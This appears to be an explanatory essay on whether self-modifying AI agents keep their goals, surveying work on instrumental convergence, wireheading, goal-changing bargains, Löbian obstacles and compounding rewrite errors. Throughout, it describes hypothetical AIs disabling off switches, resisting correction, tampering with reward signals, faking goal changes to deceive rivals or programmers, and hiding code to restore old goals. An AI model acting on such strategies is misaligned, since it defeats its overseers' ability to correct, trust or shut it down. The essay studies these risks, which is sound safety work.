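The program now leaves the switch alone. The method of decision is the same, and only the goal is more complete.

So instrumental convergence is a threat when the goal is slightly wrong. If the goal is right and doesn't change, the same reasoning leads the AI to seek resources and protect itself only as far as this benefits people. Yudkowsky made this point in 2001, when he wrote that convergent subgoals were not "a killer problem" for Friendly AI. A subgoal doesn't override an agent's final goal just because many agents share it. An AI whose final goal is to shut itself down, for example, will not try to survive. But even an AI with the right goal needs accurate beliefs. If the program wrongly believed that the ambulances were getting through, it would disable the switch while intending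 to help people.

An AI can be dangerous even if little is missing from its goal. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. People would be both a possible threat to it and a source of raw material. A modest goal may not remove the danger either, since an AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

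While it is weak, an AI like this may get more decimals of pi by cooperating with people than by fighting them, so it need not look dangerous at first. Bostrom points out that if its situation changes so that it can get more by destroying them, its behaviour will change at once. Its goal would be the same as before, and it would never have been Friendly, but its owners would see a helpful machine suddenly turn on them and might well conclude that a Friendly AI had become unfriendly by itself. The argument about new motives, even if correct, would not protect them.

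### Could a bad AI make itself good?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) explained why he expected certain unsafe AIs to make themselves safe. The title refers to a machine with the goal of maximising human happiness that decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore found this scenario incoherent. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had found the same fault in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example. Hibbard objected that the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

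Loosemore argued that these stories depend on a hidden assumption that once the AI has reached a conclusion, it will act on it whatever anyone says. He called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. In his view, an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague at the edges, that its probabilities contain errors and that it often has to cut its calculations short. It would therefore believe that its reasoning was fallible while behaving as if it were not. Loosemore expected it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself so that its decisions came from many weak constraints acting together rather than from a single goal statement. He thought human minds already work this way. He concluded that even the worst-designed logical AI would never become a maverick nanny. In a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he claimed only that it would make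 itself more stable and probably safer.

Yudkowsky's question applies here too: what in the code would make the AI change its plan? When the programmers protest that they never meant a dopamine drip, the AI learns what they intended, but it will change its plan only if its goal gives that fact some weight. Knowing that it can make mistakes, it may check many times whether the drip really maximises the quantity that its code defines as happiness. If the drip does, the AI has made no mistake by its own standard and has no contradiction to discover. It can know exactly what its makers wanted without caring. Similarly, people who learn that a taste for sugar evolved to get their ancestors through hard times don't usually stop wanting cake.

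Greater intelligence doesn't remove the difficulty. An advanced AI might understand human values better than any human does, but code that people wrote earlier would determine how it used that understanding. The programmers could tell it to adopt Friendly values as soon as it understood them, but they would then have to specify "Friendly" well enough for the AI to aim at the right thing, which is the problem they hoped the AI would solve for them.

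Loosemore had a good reply to part of this. The designers could include checking code that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended, which would need no ghost. In a passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI with the goal of satisfying its programmers might satisfy them most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking them first. In his view, Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, that efficiency overrides every other instruction, and had therefore designed the imaginary machine to fail.

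Whether Loosemore or Yudkowsky is right depends on how the check works. If the AI must get approval for every plan before it acts, Loosemore's question is fair, because rewiring the programmers is a plan that would itself need approval. Yudkowsky's warning holds if the AI only tries to maximise approval, because rewired programmers would approve of everything.

Critics also accused Loosemore of winning by definition because he refused to call anything a superintelligence if it would make such a mistake. Loosemore answered that the charge fails if there are substantive grounds for treating the two kinds of machine as different. There may well be such grounds, since an AI that weighs a great deal of context is a different design from one that maximises a single formula, and may be much safer. But this doesn't show that the dangerous design would turn itself into the safe one. In Loosemore's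 description of the conversion, the AI moves its checking code to the most secure place it can find, which an AI built without checking code couldn't do.

Language models, most of which came after this dispute, are closer to Loosemore's preferred design than to the logical machines he criticised. They use context to work out what a request means, so they are less likely to badly misread an instruction. Whether a model also tends to do what the person meant depends on its training.

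## Whether an AI would choose to replace a goal it has

An AI with no resentment and no hidden nature could still decide to give up its goal, since it can rewrite any part of its code. The usual reply is that it also needs a reason to.

### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky made this reply in 2001 with the example of Gandhi, who could have turned evil but had no reason to. Yudkowsky (2006) described a similar choice: he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now wants other people to stay alive. He might be delighted with the result afterwards, but that gives him no reason to take the pill, because he wants fewer deaths when he makes the decision. In later versions of the story, Gandhi is offered the pill.

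The same chapter has a comic example of the opposite mistake. Old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect from another planet carrying off a woman in a torn dress. If someone objects that a giant insect would prefer other giant insects, the illustrator may answer that advanced aliens could re-engineer themselves to like soft skin. Yudkowsky agrees that they could, but says an insect that likes hard shells has no wish to start liking soft skin. The illustrator has assumed the human preference in order to explain how the insect would acquire it. Someone who expects a Friendly AI to delete its Friendliness may likewise be assuming a preference the AI doesn't have.

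The argument applies to far more than Friendly AI. Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, that almost any sufficiently powerful AI will try to keep its utility function. His example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, it would work against its original goal, so while it still loves books, it has a strong reason to refuse.

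Omohundro pointed out that self-modification has unusually high stakes because a change to an agent's software affects everything it does afterwards. The benefits of a faster algorithm last forever, as does the damage from a slightly altered goal. He therefore expected an AI to study itself closely before changing anything. If its designers had left its goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, it would want to write them out so that later versions of itself would know what to preserve.

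He also expected the AI to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money driving in circles. An AI that found such a loop in its preferences would want to break it. Dropping any one of the three preferences would do that, but the rule "keep your present goal" doesn't determine which one to drop, so the argument is clearest for an agent whose goals are already consistent.

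### Is the argument circular?

The argument can look circular, because the AI uses its current goal to justify keeping that goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, explain why the AI would reason this way. An AI that makes paperclips and is thinking of switching to thumbtacks needs some criterion for comparing the two goals. Since it has not switched yet, it compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to, and the old goal will probably lead to more.

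This reasoning isn't circular, because the answer depends on facts about the world. If adopting the thumbtack goal would lead to more paperclips, an AI using the same criterion would adopt it. The premise could also be false, since a programmer can build an AI that judges its options by some other standard.

The critics are right that the argument doesn't show that the AI's present goal is good. An AI that wants only paperclips would reject Friendliness for the same reason that a Friendly AI would reject paperclips. The argument gives reason to expect an AI to keep whatever goal it has, which is good only if the designers chose that goal well.

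### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) stated the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They compared three kinds of agent and found that the argument works for only one.

In their model, the agent takes an action and receives an observation at each time step. The full record of these is the agent's history. Its policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history, and its beliefs give a probability to every possible next observation.

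The utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1. To value the future, the agent adds up the scores of all later steps, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10, which requires a perfect score at every step forever.

Everitt and colleagues model an agent whose every action has two parts. One affects the world, such as a move in a chess game. The other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use from the next step on. If the agent selects the one it already has, it stays the same. They deliberately exaggerated the agent's power to modify itself by letting it make any change at any time. If even this agent leaves its goal alone, an agent with fewer opportunities to change its goal should too.

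Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action, Q(a):

Hedonistic agent: Q(a) = E[u′(h) + γV(h, π)]

Ignorant agent: Q(a) = E[u(h) + γV(h, π)]

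Realistic agent: Q(a) = E[u(h) + γV(h, π′)]

The history up to and including the action and the observation that follows it is h. The agent's present utility function and policy are u and π, and those it will have after the action are u′ and π′. E is the probability-weighted average over possible observations. V is the value of everything that happens after h if the given policy chooses the actions. The ignorant and realistic agents also use u to calculate V, while the hedonistic agent uses whatever utility function it will have at each later step.

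**The hedonistic agent** judges every future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. Everitt and colleagues proved that its best policy is to install the utility function that always returns 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this is worth 10, while keeping its original goal and playing chess for an average score of 0.5 is worth 5. The same result holds for a version of the agent that correctly predicts how its later self will act. After the change, the agent has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to collect more perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop.

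**The ignorant agent** judges the future by its present goal, but it predicts the future as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions. Everitt and colleagues proved that it is therefore indifferent between two actions that make the same chess move but install different policies, so it may change itself for no reason. It may also damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and wrecks its computer because it planned as if the computer would keep working.

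**The realistic agent** also judges the future by its present goal, but it predicts that its new policy will choose its later actions. The theorem for this agent is the formal version of the Gandhi argument. If its initial policy π₁ is optimal, then every policy πₜ that it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original goal:

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would make a worse move after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the new policy is worth less than the original, and an agent that acts optimally will not choose it. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

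The theorem allows harmless changes, such as installing a faster program that makes the same moves, or a policy that would play badly only in positions the agent will never reach. But the chess agent will not type the command, because its later self would get a perfect score without trying to win, and so would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues admit it is "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent performs well as measured by its original goal, since that goal is what it maximises. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the agent's successors will also perform well by that measure. The other two results show how easily a designer could build an agent to which the Gandhi argument does not apply.

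### Paperclips and wireheading

Suppose that an AI has the goal of making paperclips. If it keeps this goal, it will make 100 of them. If it switches to a goal that is always satisfied, it will make none, and its future self will report a score of 1,000. The three agents value the options like this:

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Switch |
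| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent compares the scores that its future self will report. The realistic agent counts only paperclips, so a reported score of 1,000 adds nothing to its total. The ignorant agent also counts paperclips, but it expects to make 100 of them whichever goal it installs.

The ignorant agent's indifference makes it easy to exploit. If someone offers it one paperclip to install the new goal, it will expect 101 paperclips and accept, but end up with one. The realistic agent will expect one paperclip if it accepts and 100 if it refuses, so it will refuse.

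The hedonistic agent's choice is a form of wireheading. The name comes from experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains neglected food to keep stimulating themselves. An AI can also wirehead without changing its goal. Omohundro describes a chess robot that counts its wins in a register, a small piece of computer memory. If its utility function depends only on making the number in the register as big as possible, the robot can increase the number without ever playing. Doing so would achieve nothing if the utility function depended on winning real games.

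The realistic paperclip agent would do the same if its goal were a high reading on its paperclip counter. It would tamper with the counter because that would bring the reading to 1,000, while making paperclips would bring it only to 100. Miller and colleagues say that in such a case people were mistaken about the AI's goal. It had always wanted a high number, and it made paperclips only until it found an easier way to raise the number.

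Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for tampering with the evidence or reward that an agent receives, and their theorem doesn't rule this out. A realistic chess agent whose goal is reward will not rewrite its utility function, but it may rewrite the program that reports who won. So an AI can keep its final goal unchanged and still wirehead, if the designers wrote the goal in terms of a signal.

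Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looked for goals that avoid this problem. He started from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. Suppose an agent's reward depends on its observations, and it expects an average reward of 0.6 without the box. With the box it can give itself a reward of 1. If the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most 0.6P + (1 − P). Using the box is certain to be better once P is above about 0.71, and an agent can pass that threshold by exploring its world.

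Hibbard's remedy was to base utility on the agent's model of the world, which it learns from its observations. In his example, he can't see or hear his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from this that they are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs themselves, so he has reason to avoid delusions about them.

In one of his examples, an agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts the next value of a variable it can observe. By watching the variable, it can be sure of the answer at three steps out of four and has to guess at the fourth, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it used the box, it would have to guess every time and would average 0.5, so it chooses not to.

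Hibbard worked through two examples like this but did not claim a general proof. An agent in a fully predictable world could stop watching once it had learned the rules, and would then no longer have a reason to keep its observations accurate. His method also requires designers to describe what they care about well enough for the agent to find it in its model.

### What the argument requires

For the Gandhi argument to work in this setting, three things have to be true of the agent:

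1. It foresees how the change would affect its later behaviour.

2. It judges the results by the goal it has when it decides.

3. It chooses the best option by that standard.

Everitt and colleagues associate the hedonistic failure with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to obtain rewards. Such an agent fails the requirement that it judge by its present goal if it is built to seek a high score at every moment, whatever goal produces the score. Agents designed as if they stood outside their world typically fail the requirement of foresight, because their model doesn't include actions that change the agent itself. Ordinary learning is not self-modification in this sense. In Q-learning, for example, an agent gradually improves its estimates of how much reward each action will lead to, but it follows one fixed rule throughout.

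No real system always chooses the best option, so an agent may alter its goal by mistake. The theorem also covers only changes that an agent makes to itself. When developers train a language model, they adjust its weights from outside, whether or not the model would have chosen the change.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had reached a similar conclusion about the Gödel machine, his design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The machine makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. According to Hibbard, Schmidhuber concluded that the machine can change its goal, by rewriting its utility function, only if it first proves that the change is useful according to its current utility function.

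Hibbard proved that his agent always keeps its policy if its discount factor is constant, its environment can neither read nor alter its program, and it switches only to a strictly better policy. A strictly better policy would have to do better after some observation, but the current policy already selects the best available action and next policy after every observation.

Everitt and colleagues object that much of this depends on how the agent breaks ties. An ignorant agent would also keep its policy if it always chose not to change when two options were equal. Under their own theorem, the realistic agent makes no harmful change however it breaks ties. This matters because designers want to know that every optimal policy is safe, and Hibbard had shown only that at least one is.

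An agent that preserves its goal may still discard things its designers value. Trying unfamiliar actions usually sacrifices some utility, so a realistic agent may remove the part of its program that makes it explore. It may also resist designers who want to correct its goal.

### What a simulated agent would accept

Holtman tested goal preservation in a simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020, revised from a 2019 paper). An agent with perfect knowledge of a small artificial world runs a car factory. It gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Later the people in this world decide to end petrol production and press a button, after which the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car.

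At the third step, Holtman let the agent rewrite part of its reward function without losing any production. One rewrite raised the reward for electric cars before the button press from 1 point to 1.5. The agent was indifferent to this, because petrol cars would still earn more and its later self would build the same cars. It refused to raise the reward to 2 or more, because its later self might then build electric cars, which are worth only 1 point under the original function. So the agent accepted changes to its reward function as long as they didn't change what it would do.

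Holtman also argues that such an agent has a reason to block any outside process that would corrupt its reward function unless stopped. The agent won't always succeed. In his example, an "Unstoppable Weasel" gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring, and the agent can't prevent it.

Another visitor, the Bribal Cat, offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes a term in its reward function that makes it indifferent to when people press the button. In the simulation, the agent refused four cars but accepted six, and its successor then used part of the factory's capacity to lobby people to press the button later. Accepting was rational because, by the agent's reward function at the time, the six extra cars were worth more than it would lose from the change.

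Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function. Each petrol car was worth 2 points, so the agent now required 5,000 more cars to accept a change. It refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. But a large penalty can be dangerous. It could lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely events, such as a giant meteorite. Blackmailers could also extract cars by threatening to alter the function, even if the threat was not very credible.

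An agent that wants to protect its goal also has to be careful about improving itself. Omohundro thought that nearly every AI would want to improve and treat any barrier as a problem to solve. For example, if its designers made it feel disgust at editing its own code, it might build another agent to do the forbidden computations. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) starts from similar premises but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Salib argues that a more capable successor threatens its creator just as a more capable AI threatens people, so an AI that understands this will often choose not to build one.

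Even copying the goal exactly may not be enough, because a goal can refer to whoever holds it, as selfish human goals do. In one of Salib's examples, an AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. If it gives a more powerful AI the same goal, the new AI gets credit only for its own paperclips. The two then compete, and the stronger has a reason to eliminate the weaker.

Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger before they can solve it. He predicts that, if the decision were up to them, they would pause AI progress at roughly the human level until they knew how to give a successor the right goal.

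The disagreement is mostly about how likely the successor is to have the wrong goal. Suppose that the paperclip AI can make 100 paperclips, and that an improved version would make 200 if it kept the goal and none if it did not. If the chance of losing the goal is p, the improved version would make 200 × (1 − p) paperclips on average, which is more than 100 whenever p is below one half. An AI that cares about its goal would therefore accept a large risk of losing it if the possible gain were big enough. For a successor that could make a million paperclips, it would accept a risk of 99.98 per cent.

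### When changing a goal serves it

An AI can sometimes best achieve its goal by giving it up. Omohundro listed three such situations, all of which arise because a utility function is physically stored.

One case is a goal about the agent's own goals. Omohundro's example is an agent whose utility is the length of time its stored utility function has the value zero. This agent does best by replacing the stored function. Omohundro thought nobody was likely to build such an agent. The 2001 proposal that a Friendly AI should treat its stated goals as a best estimate is a milder and more sensible example. An AI that wants its goals to match what its programmers meant has a reason to change them when it finds a mistake.

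An AI might also change its utility function to save memory. Suppose it wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and something else if it is false. Once it has proved the conjecture, it no longer needs the half that covers the false case, and it may delete that half. If the proof is correct, deleting it won't change the AI's behaviour.

The exception that matters most involves other agents. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the observation that an agent could add a desire for revenge to its utility function and then show the function to its opponents. If they believe that it will retaliate even at great cost to itself, they may decide not to attack. Miller and colleagues studied this kind of case in detail and gave three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its goal:

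1. It expects the change to make it better off as measured by its old goal.

2. It cares how other agents will treat it.

3. Other agents can see its goal, at least in part.

Miller and colleagues argue that changing its goal can sometimes help an AI achieve the old one. An AI that wants paperclips could keep that goal if changing its other behaviour were enough to produce more of them, but sometimes the goal itself has to change. They imagine a villain who threatens to destroy everything you value unless you change your utility function. You can't just pretend to change it, because the villain has a scanner that can read it.

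Suppose the paperclip AI faces a rival that wants thumbtacks. If they fight, the AI will end up with 40 paperclips. If it visibly adopts a compromise goal that gives weight to both products, the rival will cooperate and the AI will end up with 70. The AI still has its original goal when it decides, so it compares the two outcomes by the number of paperclips and adopts the compromise goal.

The AI would give up less by only promising to share, but the rival has no reason to believe the promise, because both know the AI would do better by breaking it once the rival had lowered its guard. A real change of goal solves the problem because the AI will then want to share.

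The AI would do better still if it could fake the change. Suppose a successful trick would give it 100 paperclips and a failed one would lead to the fight. If the chance of being caught is q, the trick yields an average of 100 × (1 − q) + 40q paperclips, which is more than the 70 from a sincere change as long as q is below one half. So the AI will change sincerely only if its rival is good at detecting lies. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and they expect many AIs to provide it by making their code easier to read. They also warn that an AI could hide a virus near its code to restore the old goal later.

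Bargaining gives an AI similar reasons to change its goals. Two agents might have to agree on how to divide 100 dollars or both get nothing. If one would be miserable with less than 80 and the other can see this, the first will probably get 80. If both have made themselves this stubborn, neither gets anything.

In one example, a paperclip AI that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips. The enemies make green paperclips to hurt it, so the world ends up with more paperclips, as the AI originally wanted.

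None of this contradicts the theorems. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations do not depend on its self-modifications, and Hibbard assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's program. A rival that reads the AI's code and responds to what it finds violates both assumptions. As in the Gandhi argument, the AI still judges the change by its present goal, but here making the change serves that goal better.

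How much an AI would change its goal depends on the competition. Miller and colleagues think that an AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change its goal, and that one with a few strong rivals would change it somewhat. In an earlier version of the paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), they describe an extreme case in which many AIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, any that falls slightly behind dies, and they can't agree to compete less.

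Suppose that each AI gives a fraction p of its utility function to being a good ally or a frightening enemy, and the rest to its original goals. An AI with a slightly higher p gets slightly more resources, so the AIs with a lower p die out and p rises towards one, until the survivors have almost nothing left of their original goals. All the AIs would be better off, judged by those goals, if they could agree to limit p, but each would have a reason to cheat.

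### Does a bargain make an AI unfriendly?

A Friendly AI that makes such a bargain doesn't necessarily become unfriendly. Suppose the numbers in the example measure human welfare instead of paperclips. The AI can fight a rival and leave people with 40, or adopt a compromise goal and leave them with 70. Most people would want it to compromise. Its new goal gives some weight to something other than human benefit, but it doesn't lead to serious harm, so the AI has not become unfriendly. People still lose something in the long run, because the AI will keep giving weight to the rival's goal even if the rival disappears.

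A desire for revenge is more dangerous. Suppose that without one, a Friendly AI faces a 10 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people. If it visibly adopts one, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but its retaliation would kill another 4,000. The expected number of deaths is:

No desire for revenge: 0.10 × 1,000 = 100

Desire for revenge: 0.01 × 5,000 = 50

The AI can halve the expected number of deaths by making itself want to hurt people who attack it. If the attack comes anyway, the AI will kill 4,000 people because it wants to. By any reasonable definition it is then hostile, at least towards its attackers, and it became so because it cared about human life. It would avoid this if it could deter attackers in another way, such as through its reputation, but the Gandhi argument doesn't guarantee that it will find one.

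A series of bargains can also leave an AI with a goal that its original goal would never have allowed. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI both adopt a goal that gives each product half the weight. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If war would leave 50 of each product and joining the third AI would lead to 120 thumbtacks and no paperclips, then under the compromise goal war is worth 50 and joining is worth 60, so both AIs join. The former paperclip AI has agreed to every change and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

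A Friendly AI could go wrong in the same way. It might give a partner's goal half the weight in its decisions because doing so helps people, and later abandon people to serve the new goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that when an AI changes its goal, it should also make itself strongly averse to any later change that would be worse by the standard of its original goal. In the example, the former paperclip AI would then have refused to join. But the AI has to define this aversion carefully, because a partner will not trust a compromise that the AI can easily undo.

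The same pressure can make an unfriendly AI friendlier. Miller and colleagues begin their paper with a story about a paperclip AI whose frightened programmers may switch it off. The AI gives half the weight in its utility function to their wishes, and later a third to the flourishing of humanity, because it will make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. It considers just pretending to change its utility function, but decides that they would probably catch it.

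In these stories the AI moves towards whatever the agents with power over it want to see. As long as people can inspect an AI and switch it off, the pressure on it is mostly towards Friendliness or a convincing imitation of it. If its strongest rivals are other AIs with no interest in people, the pressure is towards whatever those AIs want.

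## Mistakes in self-modification, and how they add up

An AI that wants to keep its goal, and turns down every bargain that would change it, can still lose it by accident. It has to write a successor that shares the goal, and it may fail without noticing. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't cover such mistakes, because their realistic agent always finds the best action. A real AI would have to judge a long and complicated program, often one meant to be smarter than itself.

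### Drift, then freeze

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected such mistakes to be normal. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he described a default case in which researchers with shallow insights build an AI that becomes able to improve itself. At first its changes are haphazard. They improve it on the whole, but some may also alter its values. Once it is clever enough to guarantee the results of its changes, its values "freeze (forever)".

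The freeze is the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted, but it comes too late to protect the original goal. By then the AI wants to keep whatever goal it has ended up with, and has the skill to do so. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that nobody had made Friendly, but a Friendly AI with equally poor methods could also drift to a different goal and then preserve it. The dangerous period lasts from when the AI can first rewrite itself until it can do so reliably.

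Yudkowsky hoped that a Friendly AI would never make a change that might alter its values. He wanted techniques that could guarantee this through "a billion sequential self-modifications". The guarantee would cover the test the AI uses to choose its actions, not the effects of those actions. This restriction is sensible because a programmer may be able to prove that a new program applies the same test as the old one, but nobody can prove what will happen in the world.

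### How small risks add up

If each rewrite keeps the goal with probability 1 − ε, the chance that it survives n rewrites is

P = (1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in 1,000, the goal has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving one rewrite but only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, ε would have to be about one in 100,000. For the same chance over a billion rewrites, it would have to be about one in 100 billion.

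Testing can't establish figures like these. An engineer who has seen N rewrites succeed and none fail can be 95 per cent confident that ε is below about 3/N. Showing that it is below 0.00001 would take about 300,000 successful rewrites, and she would have to know that each one had kept the goal.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the old version of the AI and its engineers examine each new version before it takes over, and catch 99 errors out of 100, an ε of 0.001 falls to 0.00001. The chance of keeping the goal through 1,000 rewrites rises from 37 to 99 per cent. But the check has to happen before the switch, or be done by someone who still has the original goal, because an AI with an altered goal has no reason to restore the old one.

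When errors have a common cause, the risk to the goal need not grow with each rewrite. Suppose the AI uses one method for all 1,000 rewrites, the method has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being faulty, and a faulty method ruins the goal while a sound one never does. The goal then has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving all the rewrites. But if the AI also uses the faulty method to check its work, the check will find nothing wrong.

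The error rate may also fall as the AI gets better at programming. If the first rewrite carries a 5 per cent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the goal has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving, however many rewrites follow. This is a numerical example of the drift-then-freeze picture. About half of the total risk comes from the first rewrite, which suggests that human supervision is most valuable at the beginning.

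Finally, the formula treats a goal as either kept or lost, although many errors would only shift it slightly. Suppose each rewrite moves the goal by a thousandth of the distance to something harmful. After 1,000 rewrites, the goal will typically have moved about 3 per cent of the way if the shifts go in random directions, but the whole way if they all go in the same direction. They could easily go in the same direction if the AI keeps whatever improves its performance. For example, it might run a little faster each time it pays less attention to side effects.

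### Agents that are almost rational

The compounding formula takes the risk of each rewrite as given. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked which kinds of imperfection let an agent get worse over time. They took over the model of Everitt and colleagues and made the agent imperfect in four ways:

- An ε-optimiser may choose actions that are slightly worse than the best one. The value it expects from now on is at most ε below the maximum.
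- A misaligned agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step.
- An ignorant agent has slightly wrong beliefs. The probability it gives to any set of possible observations is off by at most ε.
- An impatient agent discounts the future more heavily than it should.

The misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents always choose the best action according to what they believe and want. Tětek and colleagues found that their losses do not grow with time, and that the ability to modify themselves makes these losses no worse. The losses of an ε-optimiser can grow exponentially. At step t, the most it can lose on average from then on is

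min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

where γ is the discount factor and 1 / (1 − γ) is the most that any agent could gain. The following figures are for γ = 0.9, so that the maximum is 10, and ε = 0.01:

| Agent | Loss at step 1, at most | At step 45 | At step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser | 0.01 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ignorant | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The ε-optimiser starts out as much the best of the three, and by step 67 it may be worthless.

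In the proof, a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the first step, because the agent discounts it. The agent tolerates a total loss of ε when it starts, so δ can be as large as ε / γ^(t−1). To show that such losses can occur, Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent with two possible actions, one worth 1 point and the other worth nothing. With the figures in the table, it takes the good action for 66 steps, replacing its policy with a new one each time, and then takes the bad action forever. Discounted to the first step, everything after step 66 is worth at most 0.9^66 × 10, or less than 0.01, so the plan is within the agent's margin of error.

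An agent that optimises perfectly would reject this plan. It judges the plan by its own utility function, which may be slightly wrong, and accepts no avoidable loss of utility, however distant. It therefore passes the same function on to each successor. In the worst case, it overrates a bad action by 0.01 and underrates a good one by 0.01, so it loses 0.02 at every step, which adds up to 0.2 with discounting.

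A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. Under the formula for impatient agents, an agent that uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.95 can lose about 8.5 of a possible 20 points. Limited knowledge is safer only in that self-modification doesn't add to the damage.

The exponential result also depends on what the designers want. If they discount the future as heavily as the agent does, they lose only ε, as guaranteed. The problem arises when they care about the distant future and added discounting only to make the calculations manageable. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. An error of a thousandth of the maximum can grow to the maximum in about 66 steps when γ is 0.9, and in nearly 700 when γ is 0.99.

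Tětek and colleagues studied the worst case, and say that not every such agent will do so badly. Like Everitt and colleagues, they gave the agent unlimited power to change itself, and they gave no human the power to correct it. Their comparison somewhat favors the agent that cannot modify itself, because they assume that it stays within its margin of error in every situation it meets. Still, they identify a real weakness in the Gandhi argument. An AI can be almost perfectly rational today and accept a successor that is not. Telling the AI about its margin of error would not necessarily help, since it would reason about that information with the same margin of error.

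### Trusting a successor by proof

Testing could never give enough confidence in a billion rewrites, so some researchers turned to mathematical proof. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals. They called these agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor.

The agent cannot check everything its successor will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle. The agent therefore needs a general argument that whatever its successor does will be good.

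*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through an example of such an argument. The agent in the example has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing. A clever component that the designers do not fully trust suggests another action, with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it uses the fallback.

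Now the agent considers building a successor of the same design. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will depart from its fallback only if it has a proof that the new action is at least as good.

2. Whatever the successor can prove is true.

3. So the successor will do at least as well as its fallback.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step is the problem, because if the successor uses the same formal system (the same axioms and rules of proof), the agent has to prove inside this system that everything provable in it is true.

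Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. For any statement S, if a system can prove "if S is provable here, then S is true", it can also prove S. Although the condition looks harmless, because we expect anything provable to be true, a system that proves this condition for every statement also proves it for "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it can prove anything.

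In the example, such a system would prove that every possible action, even one that destroys the world, is at least as good as the fallback. If the agent uses a sound system instead, it can't complete the argument and has to reject the successor. Fallenstein and Soares found that their agent could not justify even obviously safe rewrites, a problem researchers call the Löbian obstacle.

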